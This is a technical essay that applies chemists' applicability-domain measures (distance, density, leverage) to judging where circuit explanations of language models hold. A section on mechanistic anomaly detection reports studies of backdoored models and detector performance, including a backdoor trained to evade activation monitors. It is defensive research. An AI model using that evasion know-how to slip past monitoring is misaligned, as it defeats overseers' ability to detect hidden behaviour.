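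They measured error by the root-mean-square error of prediction (RMSEP), which is the square root of the average squared error. On the first test set it was 0.600 for Model 2 and 0.634 for Model 5. Since the predictions are logarithms, an error of 0.6 means that the predicted factor is about four times too high or too low. To judge a boundary, they compared the errors on its two sides:

ΔRMSEP = RMSEP(outside) − RMSEP(inside).

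The value is positive if the model predicts the compounds the method excludes less well than the rest, as it should, and negative if it predicts them better.

They also reported Q² for the accepted compounds. Q² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the property in the training set, so a perfect model has a Q² of 1. The table shows results for some of the methods on the 108 compounds in the second test set.

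| Method | Model 2: excluded | Q² | ΔRMSEP | Model 5: excluded | Q² | ΔRMSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 0 | 0.616 | – | 0 | 0.633 | – |
| Range box | 2 | 0.678 | 1.798 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.037 |
| Rotated box | 3 | 0.688 | 1.533 | 2 | 0.634 | 0.021 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 0.368 | 21 | 0.643 | 0.051 |
| Euclidean distance from the centre | 12 | 0.718 | 0.753 | 11 | 0.673 | 0.367 |
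| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5 | 0.624 | 0.162 | 6 | 0.621 | −0.275 |
| City-block distance to five neighbours | 11 | 0.741 | 0.944 | 8 | 0.657 | 0.310 |
| Density | 46 | 0.766 | 0.374 | 47 | 0.813 | 0.455 |

The three distances are different measures of how far apart two compounds are. For each distance method, the boundary is the value that 95% of the training compounds do not exceed. The density method excludes compounds in regions where training compounds are sparse.

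Density gave the most accurate predictions for both models, but it excluded many compounds. For Model 5, it raised Q² from 0.633 to 0.813 by excluding 47 of the 108 compounds (43.5%). The Q² figures imply that the excluded compounds were harder to predict, with an error of about 1.03 log units (a factor of eleven), compared with 0.58 (a factor of four) for the accepted compounds. The convex hull excluded 21 compounds but raised Q² by only 0.010, so excluding many compounds isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy much.

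For Model 2, the five-neighbour distance excluded only 11 compounds but achieved more than four-fifths of the gain in Q² that density achieved by excluding 46. Sahigara and colleagues point to three compounds whose bioconcentration the model badly underestimated, and which several methods excluded. Almost any boundary that excludes these three compounds will appear to work well.

The table also shows why ΔRMSEP needs to be read together with coverage. The range box has the highest ΔRMSEP, 1.798, because it excluded just two compounds with very large errors. It accepted the other 106, including many that the model predicted poorly. Someone who chose a method by ΔRMSEP alone would pick the range box for Model 2, although it gives a much lower Q² than density or the five-neighbour distance.

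### When the same measure helps and misleads

Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between descriptors, had a ΔRMSEP of 0.162 for Model 2 and −0.275 for Model 5, so for Model 5 it excluded some of the better predictions. The compounds and the rule for setting the boundary were the same for both models, but their descriptors and errors differed. These results come from only five and six excluded compounds, so neither value is precise, but they give little reason to assume that a measure that works for one model will work for another.

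A larger contrast in the same paper is probably a misprint. For Euclidean distance to the five nearest neighbours, the paper reports a ΔRMSEP of 0.859 for Model 2 and −0.331 for Model 5 on the first test set. But excluding eight compounds left Model 2's Q² unchanged at 0.797, so the model must have predicted those eight about as well as the others, and its ΔRMSEP should be close to zero. The Q² figures for the second test set imply a ΔRMSEP of about 0.86, so the 0.859 most likely belongs to that set. The −0.331 is consistent with the other figures but depends on a single excluded compound.

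Moving the boundary can also reverse a result. With Euclidean distance from the centre, Model 2 had a ΔRMSEP of 0.146 on the first test set when the boundary excluded seven compounds, but −0.064 when a stricter boundary excluded 15. Sahigara and colleagues chose the 95% rule partly because it gave good results on these same test sets, so the distance methods look somewhat better here than they would on new data.

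Strict boundaries can exclude many test compounds even when they are a random fifth of the same collection as the training compounds, as in the first test set. The range box accepted all 95, but for Model 2 the convex hull excluded 22 and the density method excluded 29. The model predicted the 22 slightly better than the rest. A compound can thus lie outside a strict boundary just because 378 training examples don't fill a five-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers will probably have the same problem if they draw a tight boundary around a few hundred discovery prompts.

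### Newer comparisons

All the measures in that comparison use a compound's descriptors but not the model's prediction for it. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, also tested measures of the model's uncertainty. They did the work for the drug company GSK, which wanted to know when to trust predictions of vaccine yield, but they used five public datasets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality.

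They sorted the test cases by each measure, from most to least trustworthy, and counted how many they could accept before the average error exceeded a fixed limit. The best general method was to train several copies of a model on different random samples of the data and measure how much their predictions disagreed. Averaged over the datasets, this covered 62.1% of cases, compared with 47.9% for leverage (a measure of distance from the centre of the training data) and 46.1% for distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. But the ranking varied between datasets, and on Californian house prices leverage covered 67.6% of cases and disagreement 47.8%.

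They also tried a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible values for each weight and so gives a range of predictions. Its uncertainty estimates covered 44.6% of cases when used to judge other models' predictions and 67.9% when used to judge its own. Part of the difference may reflect the accuracy of the predictions, because a more accurate model can cover more cases before it reaches the limit. Still, one model's uncertainty may not be a good guide to another's errors.

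*Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, a 2026 study of whether drugs can enter the brain, used its model's own errors to help define the applicability domain. The researchers placed 13 test compounds outside the domain, nine because their descriptors were unusual and four because the model's errors on them were large. The error was 0.435 for the 199 test compounds inside and 0.960 for the 13 outside, a difference (ΔRMSEP) of 0.525. Excluding compounds because of their large errors guarantees a higher error outside. This rule also can't be applied to a new compound, because it requires the value that the model is supposed to predict.

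Recent studies often combine several measures, but in different ways. *GenoITS*, a 2024 system for predicting damage to DNA, accepts a compound if any one of four methods places it inside the domain. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, a 2025 study of odours, accepts a compound only if both of its methods place it inside. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization*, an August 2026 study of enzyme inhibitors, uses structural similarity, distance to five neighbours and leverage side by side.

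When several methods are combined, whether a compound must pass any one of them or all of them can matter more than which methods are chosen. If four independent methods each accepted half of all compounds, about 94% would pass at least one and only 6% would pass all four. The gap would be smaller in practice because real methods overlap, but a report that a compound is "inside the applicability domain" means little unless it also gives the rule used to combine the methods.

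### Missing domains and reactive odorants

Two decades after the OECD principles, many researchers still publish QSAR models without stating an applicability domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models from 30 papers that predict whether chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system. They found no explicit domain for 32 of the models, or about 37%. Some of these have an obvious implicit limit, such as two models that were based on 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and that the researchers used only for other PCBs. The developers had tested 83 of the 86 models on compounds outside the training set. They were much more likely to report how accurate a model was than to specify where that accuracy should hold, and the same is true of most published circuits.

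A stated domain can also mislead people who expect too much of it. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants*, Pearce and Ibrahim (2025) used a neural network to generate molecules that might have a smell. A QSAR model, trained on 1,924 known molecules with and without a smell, gave 18,992 of the new molecules a probability above 99% of having one. Pearce and Ibrahim counted a molecule as inside the domain if its structure was similar enough to at least one training molecule.

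The share of molecules inside the domain depended heavily on the threshold. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. When the required similarity was 0.2465, the domain included 93.0% of the molecules. Raising the requirement to 0.35 reduced this to 68.5%, and raising it to 0.40 left only 55.7%. The network's predicted probability of a smell could not replace this check, because its average was nearly as high for molecules outside the domain (0.777) as for those inside (0.818).

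Pearce and Ibrahim also searched the molecules for five reactive groups, such as isocyanates, that would make them unsuitable as candidates. At the threshold of 0.35, 81.1% of the reactive molecules lay inside the domain, compared with 68.5% of all the molecules. The domain concerns whether the model can predict if a molecule smells, and a molecule with a predictable smell can still be dangerous to inhale. Similarly, a circuit's faithful domain can include inputs on which the model's answer is harmful.

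### From compounds to prompts

Researchers do not seem to have applied these chemical measures to circuits under the name "applicability domain". The comparison below is therefore a proposal, and the evidence from QSAR models doesn't show that the measures will work for circuits.

| QSAR model | Circuit or other explanation |
|---|---|
| Compound | Input |
| Measured property | Output of the full model |
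| Predicted property | Output of the explanation |
| Prediction error | Discrepancy between the two outputs |
| Training compounds | Discovery set |
| Rule for the applicability domain | Domain test |

The principle of a defined endpoint applies well to circuits. Laboratories can get different values for the same property by using different protocols, so a QSAR developer has to name the protocol. For a circuit, the corresponding choices are the type of ablation, the measure of discrepancy and the level of detail.

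A QSAR model can be useful to a regulator even if nobody knows why it works, whereas a circuit is itself a claim about mechanism. Matching outputs are therefore weaker evidence for a circuit than for a QSAR model, and the third check in the stepwise approach matters more. For the IOI circuit, one could check where the S-inhibition heads attend when the full model reads a new prompt. One of these heads divides its attention on DoubleIO prompts, which repeat both names. That would be a reason to exclude these prompts from the domain even though the circuit answers them correctly.

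Descriptors are another weak point in the comparison. Model 2 receives only five numbers about each compound, so two compounds with the same five numbers must get the same prediction, and those numbers are a natural choice for drawing a boundary. A language model receives the whole text, and researchers have to decide which features of it to measure. DoubleIO looks the same as the original task if they record the number of different people in a prompt, but clearly different if they record how often each name occurs. They could not tell from the distance or density methods alone that the first choice was poor.

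Distance from the training data is also more directly related to error in a QSAR model, because developers fit the model's parameters to those data. A circuit's weights come from training the whole language model on a vast amount of text, and the discovery set only determines which components researchers keep. A circuit may therefore hold on inputs far from its discovery set, as the copying circuits did, or fail very close to it, as the IOI circuit sometimes does.

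The biggest difference is an advantage for interpretability researchers, who can run both the full model and the circuit on a new prompt and compare the outputs. A chemist with a new compound needs a laboratory experiment to find its true bioconcentration factor, which is why regulators look at similar compounds whose values they know. The results on bioconcentration often depended on fewer than a dozen excluded compounds, but researchers have already run the IOI circuit on 100,000 prompts. They could therefore test a proposed boundary much more thoroughly than Sahigara and colleagues could.

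A domain test is often unnecessary for a single prompt if the only question is whether the outputs match. The test can save computation when the check involves interchange interventions, since testing one new prompt against 512 others in both directions takes 1,024 swaps. It is most useful for inputs that nobody has yet, such as the requests users will send next month. Nobody can run the model on those in advance, so a claim that the explanation will hold for them has to depend on a description of them.

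## Distance and density measures for circuit explanations

A domain test for new inputs needs measurements of each input and a rule for comparing them with the discovery set. Such rules are easy to find. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes free software for chemists that includes 11 of them, and most should run just as well on numerical measurements of prompts. Choosing what to measure is harder. If two prompts have identical measurements, no rule can accept one and reject the other.

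Nobody seems to have compared these measures with a circuit's failures, so the closest evidence comes from materials science and from work on detecting unusual inputs to neural networks.

### What to measure about a prompt

| Descriptors | Example for an IOI prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Length, number of names, how often each occurs | Someone has to know which features matter |
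| Activations inside the circuit | Outputs of the 26 heads | Omit everything else in the model |
| Activations outside the circuit | Outputs of the other 118 heads and the MLP blocks | Change with many things that don't affect the task |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Which recognisable concepts are active | May include no feature for the difference that matters |
| Attribution scores | Estimated effect of ablating each component on the logit difference | The estimates can be poor |

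A program can count names without running the model, and people can understand a boundary defined by such features. But GPT-2 small sometimes chooses a different name when the object in the sentence changes, and a table without a column for the object can't show this.

Activations inside the circuit look like the natural choice, since the explanation is about them. Their weakness follows from how researchers find circuits. Suppose the model's logit difference is

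M(x) = c(x) + g(x),

where c(x) comes from the circuit and g(x) is what one other component adds directly to the output. If g(x) is close to zero on every discovery prompt, circuit discovery will leave that component out. Now take an unusual prompt on which the circuit's activations have ordinary values, with c(x) = 3.5, but the other component becomes active and adds −4. The model's logit difference is −0.5, so it prefers the wrong name while the circuit still prefers the right one. Any measure computed from the circuit's activations treats this prompt as ordinary, because those activations are ordinary.

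Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that something like this happens when a romantic object appears in an IOI sentence, though they had few cases. A component outside the circuit can also change what the circuit's heads do, and measurements inside the circuit may then reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this when they traced part of the object's influence through the published circuit's S-inhibition heads.

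Measuring everything outside the circuit removes the blind spot but adds a great deal of irrelevant variation. In GPT-2 small, the other heads and the MLP blocks produce 16,768 numbers at each token position, and many of them will change if a sentence is about a hospital instead of a shop. Attribution scores help here because they weight a change by its effect on the output. A common estimate for a component with activation a is

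attribution ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

where a′ is the replacement value and m is the logit difference. If one component's activation is 5 away from its replacement value but the gradient there is 0.01, its attribution is 0.05 in size. Another that is only 0.5 away, with a gradient of 4, has an attribution of 2. A distance between activations gives more weight to the first component, and a distance between attributions gives more weight to the second. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between a and a′, which is often untrue for large changes.

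Sparse-autoencoder features fall in between. In the experiment with people and drinks, they gave better results than list position alone. They also allow a simple measure, the number of features active on a new prompt but never on the discovery set.

Prompts also differ in length, but computing a distance between them requires the same number of values from each. One can record activations only at the last token, or take their average or maximum over all positions. This choice can hide a failure too. On a DoubleIO prompt, some heads mark the second "Mary" as a repeat, at a position where the published circuit doesn't use them. Recording only the circuit's heads at the circuit's positions would omit that signal and capture only its later effect on the S-inhibition heads.

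### Three distances

Let z be the vector of descriptors for a new input, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the vectors for the discovery set, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The centroid distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the mean:

D_C(z) = ‖z − μ‖.

The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together:

D_M(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

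The k-nearest-neighbour distance ignores the centre and averages the distances to the k closest discovery inputs, whose indices form the set N_k(z):

D_k(z) = (1/k) Σ_{i ∈ N_k(z)} ‖z − zᵢ‖.

To turn each distance into a domain test, one accepts only inputs whose distance is at most a threshold t. A common choice for t is the 95th percentile of distances among the discovery inputs. For the nearest-neighbour distance, one has to exclude each discovery input from its own neighbours, or its distance would be zero. The 95% threshold is set without information about where the explanation fails, so it rejects about one in twenty ordinary inputs even if the explanation holds on all of them.

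The following example shows what the covariance matrix adds. Suppose the two descriptors are the length of a prompt and the gap between the two mentions of the repeated name, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Longer prompts tend to have longer gaps, so let the correlation be 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is then

D_M² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

The point (2, 2) is a long prompt with a long gap, and (2, −2) is a long prompt in which the mentions are unusually close together. Both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the centre, so a cutoff on centroid distance must accept both or reject both. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.44 for (2, 2) and 14.4 / 0.36 = 40 for (2, −2), so the distances are 2.11 and 6.32. If the descriptors follow a normal distribution, 95% of discovery prompts lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45, and a test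 with that cutoff accepts the first prompt and rejects the second.

The explanation may still hold on the second prompt. The correlation may be only an artifact of the templates, and the model may handle a short gap in a long prompt well.

### Density and gaps in the data

Centroid distance and Mahalanobis distance both rely on typical inputs lying near the mean. Suppose a single descriptor has half of its discovery values around −3 and half around 3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 0, so a query at 0 has a distance of zero by both measures, although no discovery input is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance does better because the closest discovery inputs are more than a unit away, while inputs within a group are much closer together. An IOI discovery set built from 15 templates may well form separate groups like these.

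Kernel density estimation handles such gaps by placing a small bump, the kernel K, on each discovery input and averaging the bumps. With p descriptors, the estimate is

f(z) = (1 / (n hᵖ)) Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ) / h).

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The domain is then a highest-density region, the set of points where f(z) is at least a cutoff c, with c chosen so that the region contains, say, 95% of the probability. No smaller region contains as much, and the highest-density region can consist of several separate pieces. In the example, the true density is about 30 million times lower at 0 than at 3, and the 95% region consists of two intervals, roughly from −3.98 to −2.02 and from 2.02 to 3.98.

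The result depends heavily on the bandwidth h. With a normal kernel and h = 3, the two groups merge into a single peak, and the estimated density is highest at 0, in the empty gap between them (0.081, compared with 0.075 at 3).

### Kernel density on materials models

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested kernel density on models that predict properties such as the strength of steel alloys. They rescaled the density into a dissimilarity score,

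d(z) = 1 − f(z) / maxᵢ f(zᵢ),

which is 0 where the training data are densest. Their kernel falls to exactly zero beyond the bandwidth, so any material far from all the training data has a score of 1.

They first checked that d separates materials that a chemist would consider different. For a model of how impurities move through metals, noble gases correctly scored as very dissimilar to the training data, but lanthanides scored closer to it than expected. To ensure that 95% of accepted materials came from the trusted chemical groups, they had to lower the threshold to 0.45, where the test accepted only 20% of the trusted materials.

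Schultz and colleagues also compared d with the models' errors, using four types of model on five datasets. They counted a prediction as inside the domain if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. When they sorted the predictions into ten groups by d, error generally rose with d, and in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a threshold perfectly separated the good groups from the bad ones. However, they chose each threshold using the same groups they tested it on, which they acknowledge can overfit.

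For single predictions, the reported score is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted cases that belong inside) and recall (the share of inside cases that the test accepts). F1 was at least 0.7 in 18 of 20 combinations, but a test can score that high without separating inside cases from outside ones. If 74% of cases are inside, accepting them all gives an F1 of 0.85. In seven of the 20 combinations, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of all cases that were inside, so the chosen threshold must have accepted essentially everything. Even so, d ranked the predictions better than chance in every combination, so it contained useful information that was sometimes lost when F1 was used to choose the threshold.

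Precision also depended on how accurate a prediction had to be. For one model on synthetic data, precision was 0.93 when a prediction only had to beat the guess, but it fell to 0.19 when Schultz and colleagues tightened the error limit a hundredfold. Density could identify roughly correct predictions but not nearly exact ones. A circuit's faithful domain depends on the tolerance ε in the same way, so a density test that works for "the circuit prefers the same name" may be useless for "the circuit's logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's".

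These models used tables of features that researchers had mostly selected for relevance. Schultz and colleagues suggest that a network's internal activations could serve as descriptors for text or images, but they didn't test this.

### Many descriptors and few prompts

Activations give far more descriptors than a materials model uses. In GPT-2 small, each head outputs 64 numbers per position, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit give 1,664 descriptors at the final token alone. With 300 discovery prompts, the covariance matrix of these descriptors has no inverse, because 300 points vary in at most 299 directions.

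One workaround is to use a pseudo-inverse, but this ignores any direction in which the discovery prompts don't vary, which is where a previously inactive component would show up. Also, if the points have no special structure, every discovery prompt has exactly the same Mahalanobis distance, (n − 1)/√n, which is 17.3 for n = 300. The 95th percentile of these distances is therefore not a meaningful threshold.

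Adding a small constant λ to every variance lets the distance include directions that had no variance on the discovery set. If a component always output 0 on the discovery set and outputs 2 on a new prompt, it adds 4/λ to the squared distance. This contribution is 4 if λ is 1 and 400 if λ is 0.01, so the experimenter's choice of λ can determine whether the test flags the prompt.

The covariance estimate becomes unreliable well before the number of descriptors reaches the number of prompts. With 100 normally distributed descriptors and 300 discovery prompts, the squared distance averages about 100 for the discovery prompts but 152 for new prompts from the same distribution, because the covariance matrix fits the discovery prompts too closely. With 250 descriptors, the average for new prompts is about 1,560, more than six times the average for the discovery prompts. One should therefore reduce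 the number of descriptors, then set the threshold on held-out prompts from the same templates.

Density estimates also get worse with more features. For one materials model, Schultz and colleagues found that F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. They expected the loss to depend on the data, and it could be much larger with thousands of raw activations.

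In high dimensions, even the most central point is unusual. With 1,000 independent descriptors of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all inputs lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. Setting every component to its discovery-set average creates a point exactly at the centre. All the measures described so far would accept this point, although the model never produces anything like it on a real prompt.

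Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the lengths of the discovery prompts are spread evenly from 10 to 100 tokens, so that every length in this range has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, a length of 100 has ten times the density of a length of 10, and the 50% highest-density region consists of all prompts longer than 55 tokens, which excludes the shorter half. Rescaling or linearly mixing the descriptors doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, but taking their logarithms does.

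### Detecting unusual inputs from activations

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

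In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that distance between activations is a poor guide to whether an input is out of distribution. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from its final-layer activations to the nearest class. The AUROC for detecting pictures of dogs as out of distribution was only 0.537. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the two produced overlapping activations.

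They also showed how much irrelevant descriptors worsen detection. For classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection, they used the unusual images themselves to select the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unusual images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them from the training data alone. Interpretability researchers are somewhat better placed, because they can run the circuit and the model on any prompt they have and look for descriptors that differ when the two disagree. But this doesn't help them choose descriptors for kinds of failure they haven't yet encountered.

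The overlap between cats and dogs may even be harmless for a mechanistic explanation. If the classifier processes a dog exactly as it processes a cat, an explanation of how it recognises cats could also hold for dogs. The explanation may correctly predict that the network will mislabel the dog as a cat.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, is more closely related to the circuit problem. It is meant to flag outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal and nobody fully understands the process. It starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and this set has much the same role as a discovery set.

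Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared several of the descriptors discussed above. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" or a similar name, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob" or a similar name. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for detecting the faulty rule. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

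| Descriptors | Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution scores | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Autoencoder features | Mahalanobis distance without correlations | – | 0.729 |
| Autoencoder features | Number of features not seen before | – | 0.737 |

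The detectors' scores varied widely between tasks, which the overall averages don't show. On squaring numbers, detectors averaged above 0.96 for both models. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, they were close to chance for both. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

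On activations, the choice of measure had little effect on which tasks were easy. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, and counting new autoencoder features gave almost the same pattern (0.99). The correlation between the activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. Attribution was worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not. This suggests trying different descriptors before different distances to improve a domain test, although simply combining activations and attributions didn't help here.

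An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, often by a lot. The detectors had evidently been reacting partly to the unfamiliar name rather than to the faulty rule. A domain test for a circuit could be misleadingly successful for the same reason if every failing prompt in its evaluation also contained an unfamiliar word.

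### An alternative to activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested detectors on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. They compared activation measures with a method that asks whether two inputs depend on the same weights:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values.
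2. After each change, record the loss on the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct, and the loss on each trusted input.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations and flag the input if the average is low.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The table shows the AUROC for backdoors in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

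| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Shared dependence on weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance works when the trigger is an obvious tag and nearly fails when the model has to infer the trigger from context. This is worrying for circuits because the inputs on which an explanation fails may also differ from ordinary ones only in meaning. The new method does far better on backdoors, but a backdoor is an implanted and sharply separate mechanism. A circuit may fail because of a slight change in the balance between heads, which could be much harder to detect. The third backdoor also targeted activation detectors, so the perfect score on it doesn't show that the new method would resist an attack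 designed against that method.

The method takes more compute than measuring activations, since it needs many runs and gradient calculations. It also needs trusted inputs on which the mechanism, and not just the answer, is normal. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a less compute-intensive activation monitor first and running their method only on the inputs it flags. This would miss any input that the monitor wrongly accepts, so the threshold for accepting inputs would have to be strict.

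### Comparing circuits instead of activations

A more direct approach is to find the circuit again on new inputs and see whether it has changed. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, did this for vision transformers, which process images in the way that language models process text. Their Circuit Shift Score measures how far a model's circuit on new images has moved from its circuit on familiar ones. In one version, e₁ and e₂ list the importance of every edge on the two sets of images, and the distance is

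d = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖).

The score is 0 if the edges have the same relative importance on both sets. It predicted how well a model would perform under different shifts, and its correlation with actual performance was on average 34.1% better than that of existing measures. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the researchers set an alarm threshold using images artificially altered with effects such as fog, blur and a cartoon style. The threshold may therefore be unreliable for changes unlike these.

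Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to predict an image classifier's accuracy in a new domain without using any images from that domain. They find a circuit for each object class in each training domain, such as photographs or sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy in the new domain was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of similarity between activations.

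They argue that activation measures are bound to do worse, because two networks can produce the same activations at one layer through different routes. However, they computed the three standard measures on numerical summaries of the circuits, not on raw activations, so the comparison doesn't directly test this argument. The argument is also weaker within a single network, because if two inputs produce identical activations at every component, the network has done the same computation on both. A distance can miss a change of route only if it omits or underweights the components where the change appears. This is a reason to measure activations outside the circuit rather than abandon them.

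Banerjee and colleagues compared the Circuit Shift Score with their own score for the same type of network. The Circuit Shift Score had a correlation of 0.98 on the smallest of three benchmarks and 0.70 on the largest, while their score had correlations of 0.91 and 0.74.

Neither score tests whether a single prompt falls within an explanation's domain, since Peng and colleagues' score describes a batch of images and Banerjee and colleagues' score ranks whole models. Researchers can estimate the importance of edges on one prompt, but Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect varied widely between IOI sentences, so a score based on one prompt might be very noisy. Circuit distance could also raise false alarms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits for common and rare words that shared few edges, yet each circuit largely worked in place of the other.

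### Unfamiliar inputs and failed explanations

All these measures detect some kind of unfamiliarity, but an explanation can still hold on unfamiliar inputs. For the copying circuits, a test fitted to common words would probably reject many prompts made of rare words, because rare words have different embeddings. Yet swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt nearly always had the expected effect in the larger models, so a stated domain that excluded rare words would be much narrower than necessary.

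The IOI circuit provides the opposite example. On the few template prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, the published circuit usually chooses the right one. These prompts have the same grammar, number of names and kinds of words as the rest. If they are no farther from the discovery set than other prompts, a test with a 95% threshold will reject only about one in twenty of them. A descriptor for the object might help, but researchers learned that the object matters by studying the failures, not by measuring distance.

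The mechanism can also change without visibly affecting the output. Johnston and colleagues scored their detectors separately on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the rule gives a wrong answer, so detection didn't depend on a visible error. Rejecting such an input is a false alarm if a circuit explanation is meant only to match the model's output and still does, but it is correct if the explanation is also meant to describe how the model reaches that output.

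## Leverage and its use for fitted explanations

Distances and densities measure how unusual an input is, whatever method produced the explanation. For an explanation fitted by regression, the fitting data also determine how uncertain its prediction is for each new input. Leverage is the part of this uncertainty that depends on where the input lies. Chemists often use leverage to set an applicability domain.

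### From a fitted line to leverage

A linear regression predicts a quantity y from descriptors, using p fitted parameters that usually include an intercept (a constant term). Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n discovery prompts and one column for each parameter. The intercept's column contains only 1s. The regression assumes that

y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the true parameters and ε is independent noise with variance σ². Least squares chooses the parameters with the smallest total squared error:

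β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For a new prompt with descriptors x, the prediction is xᵀβ̂. This is a weighted sum of the observed values of y, with weights w = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Since the noise is independent, the variance of the sum is σ²wᵀw, and multiplying this out gives

Var(xᵀβ̂) = σ²h, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The number h is the leverage. It doesn't depend on y, so one can compute it for a new prompt without knowing whether the prediction is right.

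The leverages of the discovery prompts are the diagonal entries of the hat matrix, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which turns the observed values y into the fitted values ŷ ("y-hat"). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that a discovery prompt's leverage is also how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1. These leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, so their average is p/n. A new prompt can have a leverage above 1.

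If the regression has an intercept, leverage is related to Mahalanobis distance by

h = 1/n + D_M²/(n − 1).

Leverage and Mahalanobis distance therefore rank inputs identically. Adamczyk and Staniszewski describe software that lists leverage and Hotelling's T² as separate domain checks, but T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the two checks can differ only in their thresholds when the regression has an intercept. Leverage is also linked to the variance of a prediction, provided that the regression's assumptions still hold at the new input.

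### The warning value

Chemists commonly place a compound outside the domain if its leverage is more than three times the average:

h* = 3p/n.

The cutoff of three times the average leverage is a convention. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) also mentions the highest leverage in the training data and twice the average as cutoffs.

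Suppose that we have 50 discovery prompts, an intercept and one descriptor. The descriptor has a mean of 0, and its squared deviations sum to 50. XᵀX then has 50 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so a prompt at distance d from the mean has leverage

h = (1 + d²)/50.

With two parameters, the warning value is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12. A prompt two units from the mean has a leverage of 0.10 and passes, while a prompt three units away has a leverage of 0.20 and fails. The boundary is about 2.24 units from the mean.

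Papers differ on what p counts. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* uses the number of descriptors plus one, as here, but *Integrated QSAR study for inhibitors of hedgehog signal pathway* uses the number of descriptors alone. In this example, leaving the intercept out of the count would halve the warning value to 0.06, and the prompt at two units would also fail.

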